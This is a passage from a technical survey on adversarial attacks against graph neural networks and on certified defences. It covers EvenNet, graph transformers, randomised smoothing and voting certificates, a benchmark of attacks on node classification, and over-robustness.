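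Recent work treats this as an open problem. *Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Graphs with Heterophily* (2026) identifies the main difficulty as telling harmful noise from informative edges between classes. *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (2026) cites evidence that heterophily does comparatively little harm when it has a regular structure, and that the damage comes from large differences between the neighbourhoods of nodes in the same class. This agrees with experiments by Ma and colleagues, where a GCN handled patterned edges between classes but not random ones.

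### Using only neighbours an even number of steps away

A model that can adapt to heterophily may still fail if the training and test nodes have different kinds of neighbours. Lei, Wang and colleagues (2022) showed this in *EvenNet*, using artificial graphs with two classes. GPRGNN reached 95.9% accuracy when the training and test graphs were both homophilous, but 53.5%, close to guessing, when the test graph was heterophilous. It had learned from the training graph that neighbours are alike, which was false in the test graph.

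Poisoning creates a milder version of this gap. After Metattack changed 20% of Cora's edges, the homophily ratio was 0.42 in the training part of the graph and 0.70 in the test part. For nodes two steps apart, the corresponding figures were 0.52 and 0.65. EvenNet exploits the smaller gap by dropping every odd power from GPRGNN's sum:

Σₖ wₖ P²ᵏ H

where P is the scaled adjacency matrix without self-links and H is again the output of an MLP on each node's own features. With two classes, a walk of two random steps ends in the class where it began with probability h² + (1 − h)², if the steps are independent. This is 0.68 both for h = 0.8 and for h = 0.2, because the enemy of an enemy is a friend. It falls to 0.5 when h is 0.5, so an attack that leaves the edges unrelated to class still removes the information.

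On the artificial graphs, EvenNet scored 95.3% when the test graph was homophilous and 94.6% when it was heterophilous. The benefit on real graphs was much smaller. Under Metattack on Cora, EvenNet reached 77.7%, GPRGNN 76.3%, the GCN 63.8% and the MLP 58.6%. Most of EvenNet's lead over the GCN therefore came from features it shares with GPRGNN. Without an attack, EvenNet was about one point less accurate than GPRGNN on Cora and two points less accurate on Squirrel.

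These figures are hard to reconcile with those of Zhu and colleagues, who measured 48.3% for GPRGNN and 32.0% for the GCN under the same attack and budget. GPRGNN led the GCN by a similar amount in both papers, but it beat the MLP by 18 points in one and trailed it by 16 in the other. Whether GPRGNN is worth using on a poisoned graph depends on how much damage the attack does in the particular set-up.

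### Graph transformers

Graph transformers replace the fixed average with attention. The model uses the nodes' current representations to compute how much weight each node should give to every other node, including nodes it is not linked to. Most of these models receive information about the links through positional encodings, extra inputs that describe a node's place in the graph. Graphormer, for example, uses each node's degree and the length of the shortest path between each pair of nodes. Other models use random walks or the eigenvectors of a matrix derived from the adjacency matrix.

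False edges alter all these quantities, and one new edge can shorten the paths between many pairs of nodes. But degrees and path lengths are whole numbers, so a gradient attack cannot adjust them gradually. Foth, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*, solved this by extending the model to handle fractional values. A node with a degree of 3.4 gets 60% of Graphormer's vector for degree 3 and 40% of its vector for degree 4. An edge of strength 0.25 counts as a path of length 4, so a weak edge hardly shortens any route. The extended model matches the original whenever every edge is either fully present or absent.

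With these substitutes, the researchers ran adaptive evasion attacks based on PR-BCD against five graph transformers. On CLUSTER, a set of artificial graphs in which each node must be assigned to one of six clusters, the transformers were more accurate than ordinary GNNs before the attack and more robust at small budgets. Only one node per cluster has a label, and the attacks attached most of their false edges to those nodes, so the task itself is easy to disrupt.

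The order changed on two collections of news stories. Each graph in them is a tree of retweets, and the model decides whether the story is fake. The attacker could add users from other trees, with their real features, as if they had retweeted the story. Some transformers were considerably more fragile than a GCN, and changing 2% of the edges could halve a model's accuracy. One transformer, SAN, was surprisingly robust. This may be partly because the attack was weak, since on a collection of Reddit discussions the attack designed for SAN did less damage than edges chosen against a GCN.

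Replacing fixed averaging therefore does not by itself protect a model. The news and Reddit tests involve classifying whole graphs, so only CLUSTER provides direct evidence on node classification. All the graphs are small because most transformers compare every pair of nodes. The models differed more clearly after adversarial training. On the news graphs, it hardly helped the GCN, but it made Graphormer, one of the most fragile models under ordinary training, far more robust than the adversarially trained GCN. Foth and colleagues attribute this to Graphormer's ability to learn which nodes to attend to, much as GPRGNN can learn how much weight to give a node's neighbours.

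## Proving that no attack within a budget can succeed

GCN-SVD looked robust until Mujkanovic and colleagues designed an attack for it. A model that withstands every known attack may still fail against a new one. A certificate proves that no attack within a given budget can change a prediction. Attacks give an upper bound on robustness, and certificates give a lower bound. If an attack changes a prediction by altering four edges and a certificate proves that altering one edge cannot, the smallest successful attack alters two, three or four.

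The most direct proof is to try every attack within the budget. Chen and colleagues tried every change of one edge at each node in Cora, and about 20% of the nodes kept their predicted class every time. This proves that no such change can succeed against those nodes in that trained GCN. But there are more than 10¹⁵ possible combinations of five changes at one target in Cora-ML. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (2025) uses a constraint solver to avoid checking combinations one by one. Its comparison with an earlier tool still used a budget of only two deleted edges, and the method covers added edges only if the user lists the candidates in advance.

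### Randomised smoothing

Larger budgets become manageable if the owner replaces the model with a majority vote over random copies of the graph. Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, adapted this method, called randomised smoothing, to GNNs:

1. Make a copy of the graph in which each existing edge disappears with probability p₋ and each missing edge appears with probability p₊.
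2. Run the GNN on the copy and record the class it predicts for the node.
3. Repeat many times and predict the most common class.

The proof uses only the recorded classes, so it works for any GNN. It compares the random copies of the clean graph with those of the attacked graph. Let p₋ = 0.4 and p₊ = 0.001, and suppose an attacker links paper P to a theory paper S. This edge appears in 0.1% of the copies of the clean graph and in 60% of the copies of the attacked graph. The rest of the graph has the same distribution in both sets of copies.

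Suppose the GNN classifies P correctly in 99.95% of the clean copies. In the worst case, the 0.05% it gets wrong all contain the false edge, which makes up half of the 0.1% of copies with that edge. After the attack, 60% of copies contain the edge, so the GNN would be wrong in at most half of those, or 30% of all copies. The majority is still correct, whatever S's features are.

For a deletion, the same argument gives a condition that is much easier to meet. An existing edge is already missing from 40% of the clean copies, and an attacker who deletes it raises this to 99.9%. The majority vote stays correct if the GNN was right in just over 80% of the clean copies.

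When the attacker makes several changes, the proof groups the copies by how many of those changes they contain, and assigns the errors to the groups that the attack makes more common. An attack with r changes gives r + 1 groups, regardless of the size of the graph. The table shows the share of clean copies that the classifier must label correctly.

| Changes by the attacker | Deletions | Additions |
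|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 99.92% |
| 2 | 92.0% | 99.94% |
| 3 | 96.8% | 99.9998% |

The owner can only estimate this share from a sample, so the guarantee holds with a stated probability. Bojchevski and colleagues used a million copies and 99% confidence. Even if the model assigns all million copies the same class, the true error rate could still be almost five in a million. Certifying three additions requires an error rate below two in a million, so with this noise the method cannot certify more than two additions.

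### Why additions are harder to certify

A larger p₊ would raise that limit, but real graphs have far more missing edges than existing ones, so even a small p₊ adds many random edges. Bojchevski and colleagues calculate that a probability of just 0.01 would give each paper in Cora-ML about 28 random links, compared with the average of about six real ones. Earlier certificates used one probability for both additions and deletions. If that probability is small enough to preserve the graph, it offers little protection against deletions. With p₋ = p₊ = 0.01, certifying a prediction against even one deletion requires 99.5% agreement. Separate probabilities let the owner delete many edges at random while adding few.

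Even so, the noise is considerable. With p₋ = 0.4 and p₊ = 0.001, a paper in the 2,485-node version of Cora keeps about 2.4 of its four links on average and gains about 2.5 random ones. In Zhu and colleagues' tests with these settings, the smoothed GCN reached 74.4% accuracy, compared with 83.1% for the ordinary one.

Certifying predictions against added edges is hard partly because nodes with few links are vulnerable to them. If one added edge can change a prediction, no method can certify that prediction against additions.

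A certificate against edge deletions can also cover false edges that an attacker has already added. If the graph contains three false edges, deleting them gives the clean graph, so a prediction certified against three deletions must be the same on the clean graph. This assumes that the GNN's weights are the same in both cases, so the guarantee does not cover damage done through training.

On Cora, Zhu and colleagues certified the GCN's correct predictions against an average of 0.06 additions or 1.75 deletions. APPNP, which repeatedly mixes in predictions based on each node's own features, averaged 1.86 additions, close to the limit of two, and 8.52 deletions. All the models with a separate term for the node itself had larger averages than the GCN, but they ranked differently than they did under attack. CPGNN did much better than GPRGNN against Nettack and Metattack, yet it averaged only 0.14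 additions, compared with 0.63 for GPRGNN.

A model that uses little information is also easier to certify as stable, and one that always predicts the same class would get a perfect certificate. On FB100, the smoothed GCN was certified against 1.14 additions on average, far more than on Cora, but its accuracy on the two-class task was only 54%.

Changing how the model combines neighbours can also help. *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation* (2020) replaced the average with the Soft Medoid, which gives less weight to outliers. Its advantage was clearest for added edges, where it could certify around half of the nodes that had few links.

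### Counting votes against poisoning

Randomised smoothing of this kind treats the trained GNN as fixed. A poisoning certificate also has to cover every set of weights that training could produce from the altered data. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, did this for images by splitting the training data into k separate parts, training one model on each, and letting the models vote. A poisoned image lies in only one part, so it can change only one vote.

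Suppose 11 models vote on a paper's topic, with seven votes for neural networks, three for theory and one for another topic. Turning a vote from neural networks to theory reduces the lead by two. After one turned vote the result is 6 to 4, and after two it is 5 to 5. If ties go to neural networks, the prediction withstands two changes to the training data, and otherwise only one. In general, it withstands

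r = ⌊ (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up − t) / 2 ⌋

changes, where t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 if not. Even a unanimous vote withstands at most k/2 changes.

The proof also requires training to be deterministic, so that a model whose part is unchanged votes as before. Each item must be assigned to a part without regard to other items that the attacker could alter, because otherwise one insertion might change every part. Assigning items with a hash function, which turns an item's contents into a number, meets this second requirement.

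The method certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted images on MNIST (handwritten digits), but against only nine on CIFAR-10 (small photographs).

*Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) extended voting to graphs with poisoned edges, nodes and features. In its edge-based version, each edge goes to one part, and an injected node can change as many votes as it has edges. Voting can also protect against evasion if the owner splits the input graph at test time. *AGNNCert* (2025) notes that GNNCert, an earlier certificate of this kind, could not cover injected nodes. For both poisoning and evasion, using more parts allows a larger certified budget but leaves each model with a sparser graph. *AuditVotes* (2025) describes this as the same trade-off between accuracy and robustness as in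 randomised smoothing.

### Too few labels and edges to divide

*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the trade-off is severe on common graphs. In its experiments, Cora-ML has 843 training labels. Dividing them among 80 models gives each model about ten labels to cover seven topics, and the vote reaches only about 40% accuracy, compared with 78.8% for a single GCN.

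Dividing the edges causes a similar problem. With more than about 30 parts, the vote on Cora-ML becomes less accurate than an MLP, which stays 74.0% accurate however many false edges are added. A structure certificate is useful only if its certified accuracy, the share of test nodes that are both correct and provably robust, exceeds the MLP's accuracy. On every dataset they compared, Gosch, Chen and colleagues found that the certificates by Li, Pang and colleagues fell short of this.

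Their own method, ST-GPA, fills in the missing data separately within each part. For labels, it first spreads the known ones along the graph's edges by repeating

S ← αÃS + (1 − α)Y

where Y holds the part's labels, Ã is here the degree-scaled adjacency matrix without self-links, and S holds each node's score for each class. It adds the 50 highest-scoring nodes per class as pseudo-labels. A GNN trained on the enlarged set then supplies further pseudo-labels from its most confident predictions. This order works better than the reverse because a GNN can learn little from ten labels.

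For structure poisoning, each part keeps all the labels but few edges. ST-GPA trains a GNN on the part and adds synthetic edges between nodes that the GNN confidently assigns to the same class. It may add up to 20 times as many edges as the original graph had. It then trains a second GNN, whose prediction is the part's vote. The certificate remains valid because no synthetic data passes between parts, so a false edge can affect only one vote, even if it produces many bad synthetic edges.

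On Cora-ML, ST-GPA restored the vote's clean accuracy to about 80% when dividing labels, 76% when dividing edges and 67% when dividing both. For structure poisoning, the 76% is only two points above the MLP's accuracy, so the certified accuracy can fall very little before the guarantee becomes useless. On PubMed it can fall further, since a single GCN reaches 83.7% and the MLP 73.1%.

The structure experiments split Cora-ML's 7,981 edges into 800 parts, so each model starts with about ten real edges among 2,810 papers. Most of its synthetic edges must therefore reflect the papers' words and labels. A model that built synthetic edges from words and labels alone would be immune to false edges, like the plain MLP in the study's comparison. It might also be more accurate than the MLP, which would make it a harder baseline to beat.

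The label certificate is easier to assess because an exact alternative exists for small cases. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) calculates the worst possible set of changed labels for very wide networks. The table compares certified accuracy, in percent, on a two-class version of Cora-ML.

| Labels changed | ST-GPA | Exact certificate |
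|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66.5 ± 17.8 | 68.7 ± 6.8 |
| 10% | 36.2 ± 1.4 | 32.6 ± 2.0 |

The results are similar, though ST-GPA's varied widely between runs at 5%. The exact method can handle at most 100 to 200 training labels, while ST-GPA's label certificate also runs on ogbn-arxiv. ST-GPA's structure certificate does not scale that far, because generating the synthetic edges takes too much time and memory.

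ST-GPA also assumes homophily when it spreads labels and adds edges. On artificial graphs, it began to help when 60% of edges joined nodes of the same class, and it worked well once that share passed 70%. In its present form, it is unsuitable for low-homophily graphs like Chameleon and Squirrel. Certifying against label and edge changes together remains difficult on small graphs, where the data can be split into only about ten parts and hardly any predictions withstand even one change.

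### Poisoned features, and when neighbours help

The guarantees from ST-GPA assume that the attacker does not change features. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) covers the opposite case, in which the attacker can change features by a limited amount δ but cannot change edges or labels. Its method, QPCert, follows the effect of these changes through training.

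This is possible because very wide networks train in a predictable way. With a suitable loss, the score of test node t becomes

score(t) = Σᵢ yᵢ αᵢ Qₜᵢ

where the sum runs over the labelled nodes, yᵢ is +1 or −1 for the two classes, and αᵢ is a weight that training chooses. Qₜᵢ measures the similarity between nodes t and i as the GNN processes them. It is an entry of the neural tangent kernel, which depends on the features, the edges and the type of GNN.

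QPCert calculates how much each entry of Q can change if the attacker changes features by at most δ. A solver then searches for the Q and α that harm the prediction most, with the conditions that the trained weights αᵢ must satisfy as constraints. If the score keeps its sign in this worst case, no allowed poisoning can change the class. The optimization problem grows with the number of labeled nodes, and the tests on two-class versions of Cora-ML and WikiCS used only ten labeled nodes per class. The guarantee is exact for infinitely wide networks and holds with high probability for sufficiently wide finite ones.

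In these tests, the graph made the models more robust. When the attacker could poison the labelled nodes, every GNN had higher certified accuracy than the MLP, even if all the labelled nodes were open to attack. When only unlabelled nodes were open to attack, the MLP's training was unaffected, yet nearly all the GNNs still did better at small and moderate δ. With the edges intact, averaging dilutes false features with clean ones, as it does with replaced texts. Consistent with this, the two GNNs that sum neighbours' features instead of averaging them, GIN and the tested version of GraphSAGE, had the lowest certified accuracy of the GNNs.

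On artificial graphs where the attacker could poison unlabelled nodes, denser connections raised a GCN's certified accuracy at small δ but lowered it sharply at large δ. This is probably because more neighbours give a clearer average when the changes are small, but also expose each node to more poisoned features. In the same setting on Cora-ML, giving the node itself more weight in APPNP helped only against large changes. Some of these differences may come from the proof, because QPCert's bounds are close to the damage actual attacks cause at small δ but looser at large δ.

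### Certified budgets and attack budgets

Most structure certificates cover far fewer changes than experiments allow attackers to make. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, Nettack could make about four changes for an average Cora paper, and it mostly adds edges. The smoothed GCN is certified against an average of only 0.06 added edges and APPNP against 1.86, which is still less than half of Nettack's budget. Even this comparison favors the certificates, because Nettack poisoned the graph and the smoothing certificate covers only evasion.

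Attacks with a global budget should be compared with a collective certificate, which puts an upper bound on how many predictions one attack can change at the same time. A certificate for a single paper assumes that the whole budget goes towards changing that one prediction. Metattack's 20% budget on Cora is about 1,014 changes, but the attacker has to divide them among some 2,000 test papers. Sabanayagam and colleagues derived collective certificates for label poisoning.

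Voting can certify predictions against larger budgets. With 800 parts, ST-GPA can certify a prediction against at most 400 edge changes, about the same as Metattack's 5% budget of 399 on Cora-ML, but only for papers on which nearly all 800 models agree. A targeted poisoning attack with five edge changes is much easier to rule out, since a lead of 11 votes out of 800 is always enough.

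## How dangerous the attacks are under fair tests

Most of the attack results so far come from papers that introduced an attack or a defence, each with its own victims, targets and budget. Ngo and colleagues reran six published attacks under one set of rules, against four undefended GNNs and nine defended models on six graphs. They trained models 453,461 times, and 78% of those runs were only for tuning. The six attacks were Nettack, PGD, PR-BCD, SGA, FGA (which follows the raw gradient) and GOttack (a faster relative of Nettack that considers fewer candidate edges).

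### The rules and the main result

The procedure has four steps:

1. Split the nodes at random into 10% for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing. Repeat everything for five such splits.
2. Tune each victim on the clean graph. For a GCN, this means trying 2,187 combinations of settings per split.
3. Pick 50 targets from the test nodes that the tuned model classifies correctly: the ten with the most links, the ten with the fewest, the ten with the highest margins, the ten with the lowest, and ten at random.
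4. Attack each target separately with one to five edge changes. Record the model's prediction both before and after retraining on the altered graph.

The setting is grey-box, so each attack relies on a surrogate model. The table gives the percentage of Cora targets that each model misclassified after Nettack poisoned the graph.

| Model | 1 change | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 33.5 | 51.9 | 58.7 | 62.1 | 63.1 |
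| GCN-Jaccard | 26.7 | 39.5 | 48.3 | 53.2 | 58.4 |
| GRAND | 18.9 | 33.6 | 44.0 | 49.5 | 54.3 |
| GNNGuard | 7.5 | 14.9 | 19.2 | 22.1 | 28.4 |

A single false edge flipped a third of the GCN's targets, but the fourth and fifth changes together added only four percentage points. After five changes, the GCN still classified 37% of the targets correctly, compared with about 1% in Nettack's original experiments. The main reason for the difference is that the 2018 experiments allowed each target as many changes as its degree plus two, so a paper with 100 links could receive 102, whereas here every target gets at most five. The original attack could also edit the papers' words.

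Tuning the victim models changed the attacks' success rates by 5.2 points on average. It generally made the models easier to attack on Cora and Citeseer, but sometimes made them more robust on PubMed. Papers that skipped tuning may therefore have overstated or understated the danger.

Among the undefended models, GraphSAGE was the most robust. Averaged over the three citation networks and all five budgets, Nettack's poisoning caused it to misclassify 48% of targets, compared with 53% to 57% for the other three. This fits the earlier evidence that a separate term for a node's own features helps.

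### Nodes with many links are hard to flip

The ten targets with the most links were much safer than the rest. On the citation networks, evasion attacks on undefended models flipped the predictions for only 5% to 28% of them. The next table shows the percentage of nodes misclassified under these attacks at several degrees, averaged over Nettack, FGA and PR-BCD and over the four models.

| Number of links | Cora | Citeseer |
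|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88 | 84 |
| 3 | 79 | 71 |
| 5 | 61 | 47 |
| 7 | 50 | 31 |
| 10 | 31 | 35 |
| 12 | 47 | 19 |
| 14 | 6 | 0 |

The decline is uneven, and the figures for high degrees vary widely, but the overall trend matches the worked example with nodes v and w. Attacks on features followed the same pattern, flipping 95% of low-degree targets and 12% of high-degree ones.

The choice of targets affects how strong an attack looks. Including groups of targets chosen by degree lowered attack success rates by 9.8 points on average, and by 15 points on PubMed. Ngo and colleagues conclude that earlier studies, which mostly copied Nettack's way of choosing targets, overstated the danger.

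However, their own selection is biased in the opposite direction. A fifth of the targets are among the nodes with the most links, while the average Cora paper has about four. Without the groups chosen by degree, Nettack's success rate with one change on Cora would have been about 40% instead of 33.5%. Neither figure is the share of all papers at risk, because both samples deliberately include extreme cases.

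An owner who can decide which nodes to label can also make attacks harder by choosing well-connected ones. Miller and colleagues tried two ways of choosing the training set. One labels the nodes with the most links in each class. The other repeatedly labels the node with the most neighbours that still have few labelled neighbours of their own. To reach the same success rate, the attacker often needed two to four times as many changes as with randomly chosen labels. Adding more random labels did not reliably have this effect, and neither method consistently lowered accuracy.

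### A simple baseline

Ngo and colleagues also built a deliberately naive attack, L¹D-RND, which needs no surrogate, labels or gradients. For each change, it chooses at random whether to add or delete an edge. To add one, it draws a random sample of nodes and connects the target to the one with the most edges. To delete one, it samples the target's neighbours and removes the edge to the one whose neighbourhood has the largest total feature values.

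This attack was the weakest of the seven against undefended models on the citation networks. It misled the GCN on 15.5% of Cora targets with one change and 34.7% with five, about half of Nettack's success rate. This is expected because the GCN's formula gives a low weight to neighbours with many links.

Against defended models, the baseline was the strongest attack in 19 of 45 evasion tests and 18 of 45 poisoning tests. It did best against GRAND, coming first in 26 of 30 tests. With one change to the Cora graph, it made GRAND misclassify 36.8% of targets, nearly twice as many as Nettack did. GRAND can combine information from up to eight steps away, so a link to a hub may bring in a large and mostly irrelevant part of the graph.

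The baseline shows that a defence can withstand edges chosen against a GCN and still fail against much cruder ones. Tests that use only Nettack's edges would miss this weakness. Not every defence has it, though, since the baseline was always the weakest attack on GCN-Jaccard.

### Attacks that could not finish on ogbn-arxiv

Only three of the seven attacks finished on ogbn-arxiv within the 120-hour limit. FGA and PGD ran out of memory on the full adjacency matrix. Nettack fit in memory but took about 21 minutes to choose one edge for one target, or more than 17 hours for 50 targets. GOttack took about half as long.

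The table gives the time per target for a single change, excluding surrogate training, and the percentage of targets misclassified after poisoning.

| Attack | Time | GCN, 1 change | GCN, 5 changes | GraphSAGE, 1 change | GraphSAGE, 5 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L¹D-RND | 0.1 s | 17.3 | 38.7 | 17.3 | 34.7 |
| PR-BCD | 13 s | 22.0 | 39.3 | 17.3 | 26.0 |
| SGA | 0.5 s | 36.7 | 58.7 | 40.0 | 74.7 |

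SGA easily outperformed PR-BCD when both attacks had to use a surrogate model. PR-BCD was far stronger in the test by Geisler and colleagues, where it attacked the real model. The reversal supports the view that PR-BCD's earlier lead came mostly from access to the model. With a surrogate, PR-BCD did no better than the baseline against GraphSAGE. The surrogate results come from a single split, so small differences mean little.

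Attacks on a graph the size of ogbn-arxiv are therefore quite feasible, but most published methods are too slow or need too much memory. Ngo and colleagues add that industry would still consider this graph small.

### Heterophilous graphs

One false edge did more harm on Chameleon and Squirrel than on the citation networks. Averaged over all seven attacks and the undefended models, one change misled the model on 34.0% of targets, compared with 27.8% on the citation networks. Five changes did less harm on Chameleon and Squirrel, misleading the model on 46.9% of targets compared with 52.2%.

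These averages hide large differences between attacks. The next table gives the percentage of targets that a GCN misclassified after one change, this time without retraining.

| Attack | Cora | Squirrel | Chameleon |
|---|---|---|---|
| PR-BCD | 32.1 | 69.9 | 58.0 |
| FGA | 27.9 | 62.4 | 62.4 |
| SGA | 26.3 | 52.0 | 45.5 |
| PGD | 29.3 | 47.7 | 44.0 |
| L¹D-RND | 13.2 | 24.9 | 21.9 |
| GOttack | 28.5 | 13.3 | 23.5 |
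| Nettack | 29.6 | 1.9 | 3.1 |

Nettack almost completely failed on the two heterophilous graphs, and allowing more changes hardly helped. This may be partly because it favours new neighbours with few links. L¹D-RND, which links to hubs, reached 71.5% on Squirrel with five changes, so links to hubs can evidently do a lot of damage there. Testing only Nettack would have made a GCN on Squirrel look safe.

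The strong effect of the first edge is surprising, because nodes in these graphs have many more links than papers in Cora. But a GCN is also much less accurate on these graphs, so even its correct predictions may have thin margins and be easy to overturn.

Defences seemed to work better here than on the citation networks. With five changes, the average misclassification rate was 23.3%, compared with 40.8%. Part of this advantage comes from how the test is scored. On Chameleon, GNNGuard deleted every edge, because neighbours there are too dissimilar to pass its filter. No change to the edges could then affect its predictions, so its misclassification rate was zero under every attack, as an MLP's would be. The test targets only nodes that the model classified correctly before the attack, so the rate does not include the accuracy that a defence loses by ignoring the graph. The comparison should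 therefore also report clean accuracy, as the tests by Hou and colleagues do.

A defence can also make a model more vulnerable. On the Squirrel dataset, attacks that made one change misled NoisyGNN, a defence that modifies the training procedure, on an average of 57% of targets, compared with 39% for the ordinary GCN.

### What the benchmark says about GNNGuard

GNNGuard was the most robust model on the citation networks, with average misclassification rates of 5% to 6% after one change. However, nearly all the attacks chose their edges against a GCN or a similar linear model. Ngo and colleagues excluded attacks tailored to a particular defence, arguing that in practice neither side knows the other's method. That is a reasonable test of an uninformed attacker, but GNNGuard also did well in earlier static tests. It lost most of its advantage when the attacker adapted to it, so the new result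 does not show whether it is safe.

The benchmark includes one adaptive attack, a version of PR-BCD that targets the defended model directly. Ngo and colleagues ran it only against ElasticGNN and RobustGCN (called RGCN earlier) and found little difference from the ordinary version, which chooses edges against a GCN. On Cora, the adaptive version was weaker against RobustGCN, misleading it on 49.3% of targets with two edge changes and no retraining, compared with 58.0% for the ordinary version.

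An attacker with full knowledge of the defence should never do worse than one without that knowledge, since they can choose the same edges. The adaptive attack therefore probably failed to find the best edges, so its results are weak evidence that adaptation makes no difference.

### Does an attacked node keep its old class?

All these tests count a changed prediction as an error, but a paper on neural networks may no longer belong to that topic after most of its citations have changed. Dai and colleagues allowed only one deletion because of this concern, though they could not measure how often the correct class changes.

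In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) ran their tests on artificial graphs, where they could calculate the best possible answer. Each graph has 1,000 nodes in two equally likely classes. Two nodes share an edge with probability p = 0.63% if they have the same class and q = 0.15% if they do not. An average node has about 3.1 neighbours in its own class and 0.75 in the other, which resembles Cora. Each node also has 21 features drawn from a normal distribution, and K is the distance between the two class averages in standard deviations.

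The best classifier picks the class that is more likely given a new node's features, its edges and the classes of all the other nodes. For a node with *a* like and *b* unlike neighbours, the logarithm of the odds in favour of its own class is approximately

(a − b) · ln(p/q) + evidence from the features

Here ln(p/q) is 1.44, and the features contribute K²/2 on average. If K = 1 and a node has two neighbours of its own class and one of the other, as node v did, its score is 1.44 + 0.5 = 1.94. One false edge to the other class lowers the score to 0.50. A second lowers it to −0.94, at which point even the best possible classifier would put the node in the other class.

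The first row of the table gives the best accuracy possible from features alone. The other rows give the percentage of nodes whose best answer changes when an attacker links them to nodes of the other class.

| | K = 0.5 | K = 1 | K = 1.5 | K = 3 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy from features alone | 59.0 | 68.4 | 76.5 | 92.6 | 99.3 |
| 1 edge | 11.2 | 9.1 | 6.8 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| 2 edges | 31.2 | 25.7 | 19.8 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
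| 3 edges | 53.8 | 46.8 | 38.2 | 14.3 | 1.7 |
| 4 edges | 73.0 | 66.6 | 58.1 | 25.7 | 3.4 |
| Degree plus 2 | 100 | 99.4 | 92.9 | 51.7 | 9.1 |

With Nettack's original budget of degree plus two and K = 1, the best answer changes for nearly every node. On Cora, an MLP reaches about 65% accuracy from the words alone, which suggests a K near 1. The true value may be higher, because a network trained on few labels uses the words less well than the best classifier would. Cora also has seven classes instead of two.

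If the comparison roughly holds, an ideal classifier given the altered graph would also have made many of the "errors" in the 2018 experiments. This objection applies much less to the single-edge result, because one edge changes the best answer for about 9% of nodes at K = 1, whereas Nettack misled the GCN on a third of the Cora nodes it targeted with one edge.

### Robust for too long

A model can also fail in the opposite way, by keeping its prediction after the best answer has changed. Gosch and colleagues call this over-robustness. Suppose a model keeps its prediction through four changes to a node, but the best answer switches at the third. Only the first two changes count as useful robustness, so half of the measured robustness is over-robustness.

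To find such cases, they used a deliberately weak attack, which links the target to the nodes of the other class with the most similar features. The budget was the target's degree. At K = 0.5, 30.3% of a GCN's measured robustness was over-robustness. Under Nettack, the share was 11.4%. All the GNNs they tested showed over-robustness.

One reason is that a GCN uses the features of a node's neighbours but not their known classes. A neighbour from the other class with similar features hardly changes the average, although its label is strong evidence. Gosch and colleagues therefore added label propagation, which spreads the known labels along the edges and combines them with the GNN's predictions. This lowered the GCN's over-robustness from 30.3% to 20.9% without reducing its accuracy.

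On Cora-ML, the same kind of weak attack had to make more than ten changes to flip the GCN's prediction for a typical paper with one link. The best classifier for real papers is unknown, so Gosch and colleagues can only conjecture that this is over-robustness. Nodes with one link are the easiest targets for a strong attack, so the result also shows how much an attack's success depends on which edges it changes.

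These findings do not account for all adversarial attacks, because the artificial graphs also contained many cases in which the GNN changed its prediction although the best answer stayed the same. Correcting for over-robustness did not change the ranking of models under strong attacks, but could change it considerably under weak ones. Gosch and colleagues also proved that, for a newly added node, robustness in their sense need not reduce accuracy, because the best classifier achieves both. The proof assumes that the model can represent that classifier, which may not be true of common GNNs.

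Whether over-robustness is a fault in practice depends on what the attacker has done. If someone hijacks an honest account and uses it for spam, the account's true class has changed, and a model that keeps the old label is wrong. If a spammer instead buys links to honest users, the account is still a spam account. The best classifier in these experiments assumes that every edge arose in the ordinary way, so the purchased links would cause it to misclassify the account. A model that kept the spam label would appear over-robust by comparison, but its answer would be correct.

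### Can a real attacker choose the edges?

The usual budget treats all edges as equally easy to change, although changing some requires another person's consent and a link in a payment network costs money. The tests also let the attacker link a target to any node in the graph and assume the attacker knows all the training labels.

This objection is strongest against global attacks such as Metattack, which changes hundreds of unrelated links that few outsiders could control. Influencer attacks have a similar problem because they require edits to other people's neighbourhoods.

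A direct attack with one or two edges is more plausible. Nettack mostly adds edges, which an account's owner can often do alone. An attacker who cannot change existing links may still be able to inject new nodes, which is often the more realistic threat.

Ngo and colleagues argue that real networks have much higher average degrees than citation networks, which should make their nodes harder to flip. This suggests a lower risk for established accounts with many links, but a fraudster's own account may be new and have few links, making it one of the easiest targets. An average over all nodes would then understate the risk for the accounts that matter most.

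Gosch and colleagues recommend starting with limits on the number of edges and using knowledge of the application to decide which changes are realistic. For a payment network, for example, a test could let the attacker send money from their own accounts but not create payments from strangers. This rule would exclude many of the edges that Nettack can choose, and success rates on citation networks are of little use for estimating how much damage the remaining edges could do.
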